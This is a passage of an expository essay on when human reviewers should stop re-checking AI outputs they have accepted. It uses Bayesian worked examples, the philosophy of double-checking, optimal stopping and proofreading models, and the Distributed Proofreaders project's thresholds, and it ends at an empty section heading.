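# When human reviewers should stop re-checking AI outputs they have accepted

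## What it means to accept an AI output and check it again

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. Reviewers read AI-drafted reports, contracts and code, and accept each one or send it back. This is one form of human oversight, a term that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Reviewers miss errors, so an accepted output can still be wrong, and a reviewer can always ask whether to check it again. After accepting hundreds of a system's outputs, people face a similar question about the system itself.

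Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a two-page brief on a company, with revenue, debt and margins taken from the company's filings. The analyst checks the figures against the filings, finds no mistakes and accepts the brief, which is due to go to an investment committee the next morning. That evening, the analyst wonders whether to check the figures again. The analyst may have missed a number given in thousands instead of millions, or a debt figure taken from last year's column.

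*Acceptance* is the reviewer's decision to let an output go into use as it stands. An accepted output may still be incorrect. A *check* is an examination that could reveal an error in the output, and a *re-check* is any check that someone makes after acceptance. If the analyst rereads the brief for style, that doesn't check the figures, because a wrong debt figure reads as smoothly as a right one. The analyst can expose the error only by comparing the figure with the filing, or with something else that depends on the true number. Instructions to check do not produce checks by themselves. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users get instructions to double-check AI outputs from guidelines and on-screen notices but have almost no means of doing so.

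The *detection probability* is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. It varies with the kind of error. Comparing the output with the filings will probably expose a miscopied number, but it will never expose a figure that the company corrected in a later filing the analyst has not opened. An *escaped error* is an error still in the output when someone uses it. Its *escape cost* is the loss it later causes, whoever bears it. The committee may bear most of the loss in the analyst's case, which gives the analyst a reason to underestimate it.

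Checks also take time. The *break-even error rate* is the error rate below which a check takes more time than it saves. A reviewer uses a *stopping rule* to decide, from what they have seen so far, whether to check again or stop.

### A worked example

Some round numbers make the analyst's problem easier to handle. They are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic:

- 5% of the system's drafts contain an error.
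- A check takes 5 minutes and finds an error, if there is one, with probability 0.8.
- There are no false alarms, so a check never flags a correct draft.
- An escaped error costs 1,000 minutes, or about two working days of somebody's time.

Take 1,000 drafts and check each of them once. Fifty contain an error. The check finds 40 of these and misses 10. The other 950 drafts are correct and all of them pass. That leaves 960 drafts with a clean check, of which 10 are wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for a single draft:

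$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{clean check}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.96} \approx 1.04\%$$

So the brief on the analyst's desk has about one chance in 96 of being wrong. This is much lower than the 20% chance that a check misses an error, because the 20% applies only to drafts that contain an error, and most do not. An analyst who confused the two figures would overestimate the chance that the brief is wrong almost twentyfold.

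The chance that an accepted draft is still wrong depends on both the starting error rate and the quality of the check. If 20% of drafts contained an error, a draft with one clean check would still be wrong 4.8% of the time. If the rate stayed at 5% but the check was a hurried skim that found one error in ten, the figure would be 4.5%, barely lower than with no check. A reviewer therefore needs some idea of how good the check was to know how much to trust an acceptance.

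The assumption of no false alarms understates the drawbacks of re-checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions a language model and checks the details it supplies before accepting its claim. In that analysis, extra checks lower the bound on the chance of accepting a false claim, but also the bound on the chance of accepting a true one. In the example, if each check wrongly flagged 2% of correct drafts, the first round would turn back 19 of the 950 good ones, and an independent second round would turn back about 19 more. Someone would then have to spend time clearing them.

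### One more look, or a standing routine

The analyst is deciding about one brief, while the head of the analyst's desk must decide whether analysts should keep routinely re-checking the briefs they accept from this system. These decisions should be kept separate, though people often confuse them. In the example, a clean check lowers the chance that this draft is wrong from 5% to 1.04%, but it doesn't change the system's error rate, so the next draft still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

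A good record also doesn't settle whether to re-check a particular output. Suppose the desk dropped routine re-checks months ago, on sound evidence, and tonight's brief supports a takeover bid. The error rate may still be low, but a missed error could do a hundred times the usual damage, so another five-minute check may well be worthwhile.

The head of the desk also has more options than the analyst. *Full review* means checking every output of a system, and *sampled review* means checking a randomly chosen share of them. Either one lets the desk estimate how often the system goes wrong, which rechecking one brief barely helps with. A desk that ends all its checks no longer has to do that work, but it also loses the estimate.

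Most guidance on cutting back oversight is about this second decision. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that approval requirements for AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) may relax as the agents demonstrate reliability, and asks developers to base the change on performance data. The head of the desk could use that advice, but it is little help to the analyst, who already knows the system's record and is wondering about tonight's debt figure.

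Routine acceptance can also affect later training when the product is a *learned system*, an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback, including human approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note that people's interactions with a system they supervise can be used to train it further. If the developer trains on accepted briefs, the training data will include the 10 wrong drafts among the 960 as examples of good work.

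### What stopping is not

A reviewer can stop re-checking an output only after checking it once. The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) has a vignette about a financial analyst called Michael, who uploads last quarter's numbers to an AI assistant late on a Friday, skims the summary and sends it to the chief financial officer. On Monday, three figures do not match the source spreadsheet, which Michael never opened. Michael accepted the summary but did not check it, since a skim without the spreadsheet could not have revealed those errors. In the running example, an output accepted this way would still have the full 5% chance of error, nearly five times the chance for a draft that has passed one check.

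The two kinds of acceptance can look identical from outside. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. About half of the pull requests had a silent approval, meaning that a person approved without writing a comment. The approval record doesn't show whether that person read every line and found nothing to say, or read nothing.

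Handing the check to another person or to a program is also different from stopping it, because the checking continues, though the analyst may not know its detection probability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that an AI company can delegate to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions such as whether to release a model. The analyst's firm has already delegated the drafting. It could have a second AI system compare the figures with the filings and leave acceptance to the analyst. If it also let software accept the briefs, no human reviewer would remain.

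Delegating review to AI is already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by an AI review vendor, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. AI companies delegate far more. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of internal AI agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors have still checked the rest, but the value of those checks depends on what they miss, especially whether they miss the same errors as the system that did the work.

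Trust in a system is a belief about its outputs in general, but the decision to stop checking also depends on how much effort another check takes and how serious an error would be. An analyst who has little trust in the system may reasonably stop after one check of an internal memo that nobody will act on, while one who trusts it highly may check a prospectus three times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises studies in which participants engaged more with verifying AI outputs when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. Either change could lead people to check more without trusting the AI less.

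The same work defines overreliance as accepting an incorrect AI output. By that definition, all 10 of the wrong drafts in the example are cases of overreliance, even though a reviewer spent five minutes on each and missed the error. The definition depends only on the outcome, so calling a case overreliance doesn't by itself show that the reviewer stopped too early.

### Why reviewing time is short

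None of this would matter much if reviewers had hours to spare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very costly, states the limit as an inequality:

$$V \times L \le C$$

Here V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time it takes to review one output properly, and C is the reviewing time available. Training, tools and hiring raise C, but more slowly than AI can raise V.

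At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests quickly outgrew the number of people reviewing them. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues found no jump in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though they caution that this measure is coarse and misses many defects. The company was unusually keen on AI and had no cap on spending for AI coding tools, so its figures are probably near the high end.

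Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because people with the heaviest loads were more likely to turn to it.

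In the running example, such a reviewer would have eight hours a week, enough for 96 five-minute checks. If the load doubles to 192 drafts, either half of them go unchecked or each gets two and a half minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after promotions that cut their hours per application, and that the average validity of those patents is lower.

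Organisations can also let the queue of outputs awaiting review grow. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that covers 655 firms. The working paper finds that after firms adopted AI coding agents, pull requests rose 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. The firms moved labour from coding into review, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This sample is much broader than one company, and the results count against the idea that reviewers generally respond to a surge in AI output by approving it without proper checks. The firms still had too little review capacity, so approvals took longer.

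Re-checking takes time from first checks. When the analyst spends five minutes re-checking the accepted brief, which has a 1.04% chance of containing an error, an unchecked draft with a 5% chance waits five minutes longer.

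## Whether it is rational to re-check what you already know

Some philosophers hold that once you know the answer to a question, you should stop investigating it, however little time or effort it would take to continue. On that view, a reviewer who knows that an accepted output is right makes a mistake by checking it again, because there is nothing left to find out.

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system to summarise a deposition, which is a witness's sworn testimony before trial. According to the summary, the witness first heard about a product defect in March. The lawyer checks this date against the transcript, finds that it matches, and accepts the summary for a strategy meeting. Two months later, a colleague wants to reuse the summary in a court filing. The summary is in fact correct. Should the lawyer check the date again?

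### The argument against re-checking

The argument that the lawyer should not re-check has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person should inquire only into what they do not know.
2. The lawyer knows that the witness said March.
3. Re-checking the date is a way of inquiring into it, so the lawyer should not re-check it.

Haziza's *Inquiring and Making Sure* calls the first premise the *ignorance norm*. It has some intuitive appeal, since it would be strange to say that you know who won an election and are curious who won. Weatherson's *Inquiry* (2024) gives another reason someone might accept it. If you know something, you can use it as a premise, so the lawyer could reason "the witness said March, therefore the witness said March" and end the inquiry immediately.

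As Woodard points out in *Why Double-Check?*, most philosophers of knowledge think you can know something even though your evidence doesn't guarantee it. This answers the obvious objection to the second premise, which is that the lawyer may not know the draft is correct because, in the running example, a draft that has passed one check still has a 1.04% chance of containing an error. If knowledge required certainty, people would know very little, and the ignorance norm would almost never apply.

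### Friedman's case against endless checking

Friedman's *Checking Again* (2019) starts with someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and then can't leave the house. They look at the dial, worry that they misread it and look again. Then they feel the burner, phone a neighbour, and wonder whether the neighbour is trustworthy. This obviously wastes time, but Friedman asks whether it is also a mistake about evidence. This is harder to answer because each new test gives the checker more evidence that the stove is off, and more evidence usually seems better than less.

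Friedman argues that to genuinely re-check an answer they have already settled on, and not just do so out of habit, a person must suspend judgment about it. That can be reasonable for a while, since the same evidence may justify either believing the answer or suspending judgment. But if every test is a good one, the evidence eventually becomes too strong to justify suspending judgment. From then on, the person can keep checking only by taking an attitude that their evidence doesn't support. They may still learn from new evidence they didn't seek, such as a call from the building's superintendent.

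This is much weaker than a ban on re-checking. Friedman observes that even if your doctors know which arm they have to amputate, you still hope they look at your chart first. Friedman doesn't say how many checks are too many, and allows that the number may depend on the stakes. So the lawyer may reopen the question before the filing. But after comparing the summary with the transcript again, the video of the deposition and the witness's own list of corrections, the lawyer would probably have no justification for reopening it again. Friedman explains why checking must end at some point, but gives a reviewer little help in deciding when to stop.

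### What a re-check can add to knowledge

Woodard argues that inquiry doesn't require suspending judgment. It requires some openness to being wrong or to improving one's position, and a person can have that while still believing the answer. Suppose two students know the answers to an exam, but one finishes early and re-checks the work while the other runs out of time. If re-checking meant giving up knowledge, then during those last few minutes the careful student would know less than the hurried one, which seems absurd.

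People who know something can still gain by checking it. They can become more certain, or come to know that they know it. Checking can also make their confidence less likely to weaken when new evidence turns up. Two months after reading the transcript, the lawyer may still know the date but only faintly remember the page. Rereading it would help them stay confident if opposing counsel insists that the witness said May.

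Woodard also mentions that a second check can be sensitive to different sources of error. Biologists who had seen dense bodies in blood platelets through a light microscope could look for them again with an electron microscope, which relies on a different physical process. If the first instrument had produced an illusion, the second would probably not repeat it. In the lawyer's case, rereading the transcript could expose a misreading but not a typist's mistake, while the video could expose both.

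Woodard sets aside people who only go through the motions of checking, such as someone who is certain they bought cinema tickets but looks up the confirmation to calm a friend. A lawyer who reopens the transcript just to reassure a colleague would be doing the same. For human review, though, the lawyer's motive matters less than what they look at, because if they read the line, they could still notice that the date is wrong.

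Haziza agrees that re-checking known facts can be rational but thinks the aim is still knowledge. The ignorance norm seems to follow from that aim only if pursuing something you already have is irrational, and often it isn't. Someone who has promised to wake a roommate at seven is sensible to knock on the door, even if the roommate woke two minutes earlier. Similarly, the lawyer can know the date without being sure that they know it, and re-check to make sure.

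The running example strengthens Haziza's point. The reviewers of the 10 wrong drafts that pass a check do not know that their drafts are correct, because the drafts are wrong. But they have seen the same clean result as the reviewers of the correct drafts and are just as confident. The ignorance norm would permit these reviewers to re-check and forbid many of the rest from doing so, but no reviewer can tell which group they are in.

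Weatherson puts most weight on sensitivity, following the philosopher Guido Melchior. You can't check whether a kitchen scale still works by weighing coffee beans on it and trusting the reading. Weighing them on a second scale does test the first, even if the second is slightly worse. Similarly, the lawyer learns little by asking the AI system whether its summary is right, unless the answer depends on a fresh comparison with the transcript. Sensitivity also explains why "March, therefore March" is no use as a re-check, although the premise is known and the logic is valid, since the lawyer would have reached the same conclusion if the summary had been wrong.

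An example from the philosopher Jessica Brown shows where this reason stops applying. A surgeon examined a patient in the morning and knows which kidney to remove, but reads the notes again before operating. Weatherson thinks the surgeon is right to do this, since busy surgeons sometimes misremember a consultation. But if the surgeon then stops every minute during the operation to reread the same notes, the later readings don't guard against any mistake worth worrying about. Weatherson's account gives the lawyer more guidance than Friedman's, because the lawyer can use it to ask which mistake the next check could expose that the earlier ones could not.

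### Learning that you miss errors

So far the lawyer has had no special reason to doubt their own work. Suppose the firm now tests its reviewers by planting errors in old summaries, and the lawyer finds only 30% of them. The result is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has handled their other evidence. It provides no information about the deposition itself.

Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that evidence of this kind, when strong enough, creates a duty to double-check. In Palmira's example, Andrea adds up a restaurant bill in her head and gets $45. A trustworthy source then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably distorts her arithmetic. The pill hasn't worked, and $45 is correct. Andrea should still double-check, because normally in such cases the pill does work and a second calculation would reveal the mistake.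 Palmira adds that Andrea must not keep believing the figure in the meantime. If she were allowed to keep the belief, she would also be allowed to treat the question as settled, which is incompatible with a duty to reopen it.

Andrea can double-check directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager, or indirectly, by getting tested for the pill's effects or finding out whether her source is reliable. The lawyer has similar choices. A colleague could compare the summary with the transcript, or the lawyer could look at which planted errors they missed. Perhaps they overlooked technical terms but caught every wrong date. Rereading the summary in the same way would be a poor response, since the test gave reason to distrust that method. Palmira concedes that if Andrea had reason to distrust every available method, double-checking would be pointless.

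Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, denies that evidence alone can ever oblige anyone to inquire. Falbo argues that whether to investigate further is a practical or moral matter, and that a person can often respond rationally to the evidence by becoming less confident. In Falbo's example, a detective learns that she has been awake for over 36 hours and has made serious errors in that state before. She lowers her confidence in the suspect's guilt and goes home to bed. Palmira accepts that practical reasons can outweigh the duty to inquire, for instance if Andrea is late to collect a friend from the airport, but maintains that the duty still exists.

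The arithmetic favours Falbo in the lawyer's case. If 5% of summaries contain an error and the lawyer's checks find only 30% of those errors, the chance that an accepted summary is wrong is:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95} \approx 3.6\%$$

The 3.6% chance of an error is more than three times the 1.04% that the lawyer would have assumed with a detection probability of 0.8. The summary is still very probably right, and it is reasonable for the lawyer to believe it. Whether to check it again depends on what it is for, and a court filing is a good reason to do so. If a colleague who finds 80% of errors then checks it and finds none, and the two people's misses are independent, the chance of an error falls to about 0.7%.

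Warnings about a reviewer's reliability can also lose their force. Palmira imagines fifty trustworthy people telling Andrea about the pill, one after another. Each time she double-checks and gets $45 again, she gains evidence that she is reliable about the bill, until a further warning is too weak to require any response. Weatherson similarly argues that disagreement is a reason to check your work by a different method, and that someone who has already done so can usually stop checking.

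### Accepting a summary for one use and not another

The argument against re-checking concerns what the lawyer knows, but the lawyer also has to decide what to do with the summary. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance separates these questions. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* quotes Cohen's 1989 definition of accepting a proposition as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise. Belief is mostly an involuntary response to evidence, whereas people choose what to accept. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) explain that people can accept a proposition whether or not it feels true to them.

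In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another. Soter's example is a defence lawyer who accepts a client's innocence in court while believing, on the evidence, that the client is guilty.

The decision to let an AI output go into use is much closer to acceptance in this sense than to belief. The lawyer may be exactly as confident about March on the day of the filing as on the day of the meeting. But someone at the meeting could have corrected a wrong date in a minute, while a wrong date in the filing could mislead a judge and damage the client's case. So the lawyer can reasonably accept the summary for the meeting and decline to accept it for the filing until someone has checked it again. The advice would be the same on Weatherson's view, although he would describe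 the case differently. He thinks that what a person knows depends partly on their interests and the choices they face, so the lawyer might know the date for the purposes of the meeting and no longer know it for the filing.

Many people who use AI say they already check in this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. One participant was more likely to verify an answer when an error would have a greater impact. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) often checks the links an AI system supplies when using the information for "a consequential task". Some users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) called their chatbot a teammate or a friend but still said its answers need double-checking.

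People can easily treat an output accepted for one use as accepted for every use. If the lawyer labels the summary "reviewed", the colleague preparing the filing may assume that it is ready for court. A label such as "compared with the transcript, for use at Tuesday's meeting" would show the colleague what the lawyer decided.

### Who checks the check?

The reasons for re-checking the summary seem to also apply to the re-check. The lawyer might compare the date with an uncorrected copy of the transcript, so perhaps somebody should check which copy the lawyer used. That person could make a mistake too. If people had to verify every check before relying on it, they could never accept anything.

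But a check can be useful even if nobody verifies it. The lawyer's comparison with the transcript makes the summary safer to rely on, whether or not anyone reviews that comparison. Woodard cites a related point by the philosopher William Alston, that you can know something without first being justified in believing your method is reliable, because requiring this would lead to a regress. Reviewers still need some evidence of how good their checks are, but occasional tests like the firm's can provide it.

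Deciding when to stop leads to a second regress. The lawyer could try to work out whether one more look is worth the time, but working that out also takes time, and they might get it wrong. They could then ask whether the calculation is worth doing, and then whether that question is worth asking. More thought won't end the series, since the lawyer could re-examine each answer too. At some point, they have to follow a rule without first deciding whether to follow it.

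Weatherson quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more time or effort than it is worth. Weatherson also defends simple rules for when to inquire. People can't always tell what they know, so a surgeon who always reads the notes before removing an organ may do better than one who tries to judge each time whether their memory is good enough.

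The lawyer's firm could adopt a rule like this. For internal use, one person compares the summary with the transcript. Before a filing, a second person compares every statement with the transcript and the witness's corrections. Once the required checks are done, reviewers stop unless new information comes in. Any exceptions should depend on something easy to recognise, such as whether a document is going to court, rather than on whether it is "unusually important", which people could argue about.

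The firm can reasonably use this rule if it works well across its filings, even if nobody has proved that it is the best one. The partners can revise it once a year in light of the errors that got through, but they should not reopen it the night before a filing because the lawyer feels uneasy. "Keep checking until you feel sure" would be a bad rule because it also relies on a feeling, which may not last. The person with the stove feels sure after every look but doubts it again at the front door.

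## When another check of the same output stops paying

A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on a feeling can compare the cost of the next check with the time it is likely to save. Let $q_n$ be the chance that an output still contains an error after $n$ clean checks, $p$ the detection probability, $c_1$ the cost of a check and $c_2$ the escape cost. The next check is worth doing only if

$$q_n \times p \times c_2 > c_1$$

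In the running example, the first check of the analyst's brief takes 5 minutes and saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 minutes on average. After one clean check, the chance of an error is 1.04%, so a second check would save about 8.3 minutes on average. That is more than the 5 minutes it takes, so the analyst should do it. If the second check is also clean, a third would save only about 1.7 minutes on average, so the analyst should stop.

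| Clean checks so far | Chance of an error | Expected saving from the next check | Escape cost at which the next check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40 minutes | 125 minutes |
| 1 | 1.04% | 8.3 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 2 | 0.21% | 1.7 minutes | 2,975 minutes |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.3 minutes | 14,850 minutes |

The break-even error rate is $c_1/(p\,c_2)$, or 0.625% here. One clean check leaves the brief above that rate, and two leave it below.

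Higher stakes justify more checks, but not many more. If the brief supports a takeover bid and an error would cost a hundred times as much, the analyst should stop after five clean checks instead of two. This assumes that each check is equally likely to find an error that the earlier ones missed, which is often false.

The analyst could also send the draft back without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) compares accepting an AI answer, rejecting it and running a conclusive check, and shows that the check is worthwhile only when the chance that the answer is right lies between two thresholds. If rejecting a good draft wastes 60 minutes and a conclusive check takes 5, the analyst should reject any draft with less than about an 8% chance of being right.

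### Why looking one step ahead is enough

In the running example, it's enough to consider only the next check, because each clean check makes the one after it less valuable. A third check would lose 3.3 minutes on average and a fourth would lose 4.7, so doing both would also lose time on average.

Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the one-step rule is optimal for monotone problems with a limited number of steps, and for unlimited ones under some further conditions. A problem is *monotone* if, once the one-step rule favours stopping, it would favour stopping at every later stage, whatever happened in between. The same reasoning covers a search for an object that may not be in the box, where every failed search makes it less likely that the object is there. Ferguson credits this problem to Chew's *A Sequential Search Procedure* (1967).

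The rule can fail if later checks are more productive than earlier ones. Suppose the analyst spends the first five minutes working out how the filings are laid out and finds only 5% of errors, but would find 80% in the next five. The first check saves only 2.5 minutes, so under the one-step rule the analyst wouldn't check at all. Yet the two checks together take 10 minutes and save about 40, so the analyst should treat them as a single check.

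Later checks are usually harder, though. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes early verification as catching obvious errors, while deeper verification requires independent recomputation, outside sources or an expert's time. If each check takes more effort and finds fewer errors than the last, the one-step rule still works.

### What a better AI system changes

Reviewers can also decide how long to check instead of how many times. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If there is an error, the reviewer has found it after $V$ minutes with probability $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. To minimise total time, including the time that escaped errors cost later, the reviewer should check for

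$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q_0}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c_2 - R}$$

Here $q_0$ is the system's error rate, $R$ is the time needed to repair an error, and $q^\dagger$ is the break-even error rate. A five-minute check that finds 80% of errors gives a $\kappa$ of about 3.1 minutes. Ignoring repairs, the analyst should spend about 8.6 minutes on each brief, slightly less than two full checks.

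A better AI system may not reduce escaped errors. In Lijo's model, the escaped-error rate is $q^\dagger$ for every system with an error rate above that level, because people reviewing a better system spend less time checking. When checks can't be done in part, the escaped-error rate can even rise. If 5% of drafts contain an error and the analyst checks each one twice, 0.2% go out wrong. If the system's error rate fell to 0.5%, the first check would be worth only 4 minutes, so the analyst would skip it and 0.5% of drafts would go out wrong. The analyst would still be right to skip it, because the expected total loss from checking and escaped errors falls from about 12 minutes a draft to 5.

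This only works if the reviewer has a good estimate of the error rate. If the analyst believed the rate was 0.5% when it was 5%, they would save 10 minutes of checking on each draft but lose 48 minutes to the extra errors that escaped. Lijo finds that too little trust wastes less time than too much. With a $\kappa$ of 5 minutes and a high enough error rate, overestimating the rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per task, while underestimating it tenfold wastes 33.5.

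Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate that was a tenth of the drafter's true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. The experiment didn't involve human reviewers, who may respond less sharply to a stated error rate.

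### Long outputs with many errors

A long report could contain a dozen errors that matter, compared with perhaps one in a two-page brief. Statisticians call deciding how many times to read a document the proofreading problem. Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky analysed it in 1982, and Chow and Schechner published a correction in 1985. Ferguson and Hardwick's *Stopping rules for proofreading* (1989) extended it to cases where the number of errors found varies between readings.

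The basic model assumes that the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean $\lambda$. Each reading costs $c_1$ and finds each remaining error with probability $p$, and each missed error costs $c_2$. After $n$ readings, $\lambda(1-p)^n$ errors remain on average, and the next reading should catch a fraction $p$ of them. So the reader should stop at the first $n$ for which

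$$\lambda p (1-p)^n \le \frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

Suppose an AI system drafts 60-page market reports that average 10 errors each. A reading takes three hours ($c_1$) and finds 70% of the remaining errors, and each missed error wastes six hours ($c_2$). Since $c_1/c_2$ is 0.5, another reading is worthwhile only if it will catch more than half an error on average. The first reading catches 7 errors, the second 2.1 and the third 0.63. A fourth would catch only 0.19, so the reader should stop after three, with 0.27 errors expected to remain.

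The third reading saves slightly more time than it takes. The expected total, including both reading time and the time lost to missed errors, is 11.4 hours with two readings, 10.6 with three and 12.5 with four. About one report in four would still contain an error after three readings, but a fourth reading to find those errors would take more time than it saved.

### Whether the errors already found matter

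In this model, the reader can fix the number of readings in advance, because nothing they find changes it. Suppose they find 2 errors in the first reading of one report and 14 in the first reading of another. Under the model, both reports have 3 errors left on average, though most people would expect more in the second.

We can treat a report as thousands of phrases, each with a small, independent chance of being wrong. After the first reading, every phrase that looked right has the same reduced chance of being wrong, no matter how many errors the reader found in other phrases.

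If errors can occur in only a few places, finding more of them means that fewer are likely to remain. Kim, Lee and Shin (2022) work through this case in *Collective Proofreading and the Optimal Voting Rule*. Suppose a brief has 10 figures, each with a 50% chance of being wrong, and a reader has a 50% chance of catching each error. If the reader finds no errors, 3.3 remain on average. If the reader finds five, an average of 1.7 remain, because only the other five figures could still be wrong.

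People expect the report with 14 errors to be worse because they don't know $\lambda$ for that report. The AI system may write well about some markets and badly about others, and a large catch suggests a bad draft. If $\lambda$ varies between reports according to a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/\beta$, then after $n$ readings that found $k$ errors in total, the expected number left is

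$$(1-p)^n \times \frac{\alpha + k}{\beta + 1 - (1-p)^n}$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the mean is still 10 errors, but now a first reading that finds 2 errors leaves 1.3 on average, and one that finds 14 leaves 5.3. After two readings, a third is worth doing under the one-step rule only if the first two found at least 7 errors.

The one-step rule is not always optimal here, because finding more errors than expected in one reading can make the next reading more valuable than the last. Ferguson points out that continuing is still right whenever the rule favours it, so the rule can err only by stopping too early.

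Dalal and Mallows used the same assumption about $\lambda$ in 1988 to decide when to stop testing software and release it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, a later note named after their paper, explains their rule for the case where each remaining bug has the same chance, roughly $\mu$, of turning up on any given day. The team should stop as soon as

$$\frac{f}{c} \times \frac{e^{\mu t} - 1}{\mu} \ge k$$

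Here $t$ is the number of days of testing so far, $k$ is the number of bugs found, $f$ is the cost of another day and $c$ is the extra cost of fixing a bug after release instead of before. This is the one-step rule in another form. The estimated number of bugs left is $k/(e^{\mu t}-1)$. Multiplying it by $\mu$ gives the number of bugs expected to be found the next day, and multiplying that by $c$ gives the expected saving, which the team compares with $f$.

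In the note's simulated example, a day of testing costs as much as five late fixes. The team stops after 82 days, when it has found 989 bugs and expects about 261 to remain. The simulation had 1,250 bugs, so the estimate was almost exactly right. If a late fix cost as much as a day of testing, the team would continue until about 52 bugs were left. The example is simpler than real software, where fixing one bug often creates others.

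### How Distributed Proofreaders used the model

Distributed Proofreaders is a group of volunteers who correct machine-scanned text from old books. A book normally goes through two rounds of proofreading, with an optional third for the most experienced volunteers. The group's *Confidence in Page Algorithm* describes how, around 2008, some volunteers tried to adapt Ferguson and Hardwick's model to decide when a page was finished.

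Distributed Proofreaders' volunteers had good reason to think they were reading too much. The project's *Confidence in Page Tests* reports that 57% of 3,462 pages needed no changes after the first round, yet volunteers read those pages about 3,900 more times in the second and third rounds. But the second round caught missed errors on 25% of all pages, and the third on 12%.

The volunteers also estimated that fixing an error after publication took about 47 minutes, including the reader's complaint and the reply. A volunteer could proofread about 7,050 words in that time, so another round would be worth the time only if it caught at least one error per 7,050 words. For a typical page of 210 words, that is about a 3% chance of catching an error.

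The model had left out the errors that proofreaders add. To measure those errors, the volunteers put one book through the first round ten times. The number of changes fell from 13 per thousand words in the second pass to about 1 in the fourth, then rose to nearly 8 in the eighth, mostly because people disagreed about hyphens, dashes and ellipses. In the tenth pass, proofreaders found no scanning errors, and nearly half of their new notes were about other notes. The volunteers concluded that they couldn't simply proofread until nobody changed anything.

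People who review AI drafts can also introduce errors by changing something that was right. If each reading of the market report added 0.2 errors on average, the expected number of errors would never fall below about 0.29, however many times the report was read.

Distributed Proofreaders' volunteers eventually made recommendations for whole books because they doubted that one page provided enough data. Their *Confidence in Page analysis* recommends repeating the first round if it changed more than 1 word in 45, and skipping the third if the second changed fewer than 1 word in 1,333. The first threshold saves time for the scarcer volunteers in later rounds, who work more slowly when there is a lot to correct. The second threshold is the point below which the third round tended to make more changes than the second round. Neither threshold uses the 47-minute estimate, so the rules keep the idea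 of diminishing returns but not Ferguson and Hardwick's formula.

Tools on the site show which books meet these thresholds, but people make the decision. Distributed Proofreaders' *P3 skip evaluation* advises project managers to consider scan quality, how many people proofread the book and what kinds of errors the second round caught.

Skipping the third round seems about right based on the volunteers' own figures. One volunteer inspected 136 pages from easy or average books that had skipped it and found 8 errors, about one per 4,000 words. If another round caught half of these, it would catch one per 8,000 words, slightly too few to justify the time. But eight errors are not much evidence, and the 47 minutes don't include the confusion of readers who never complained.

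### Costs that are hard to put in

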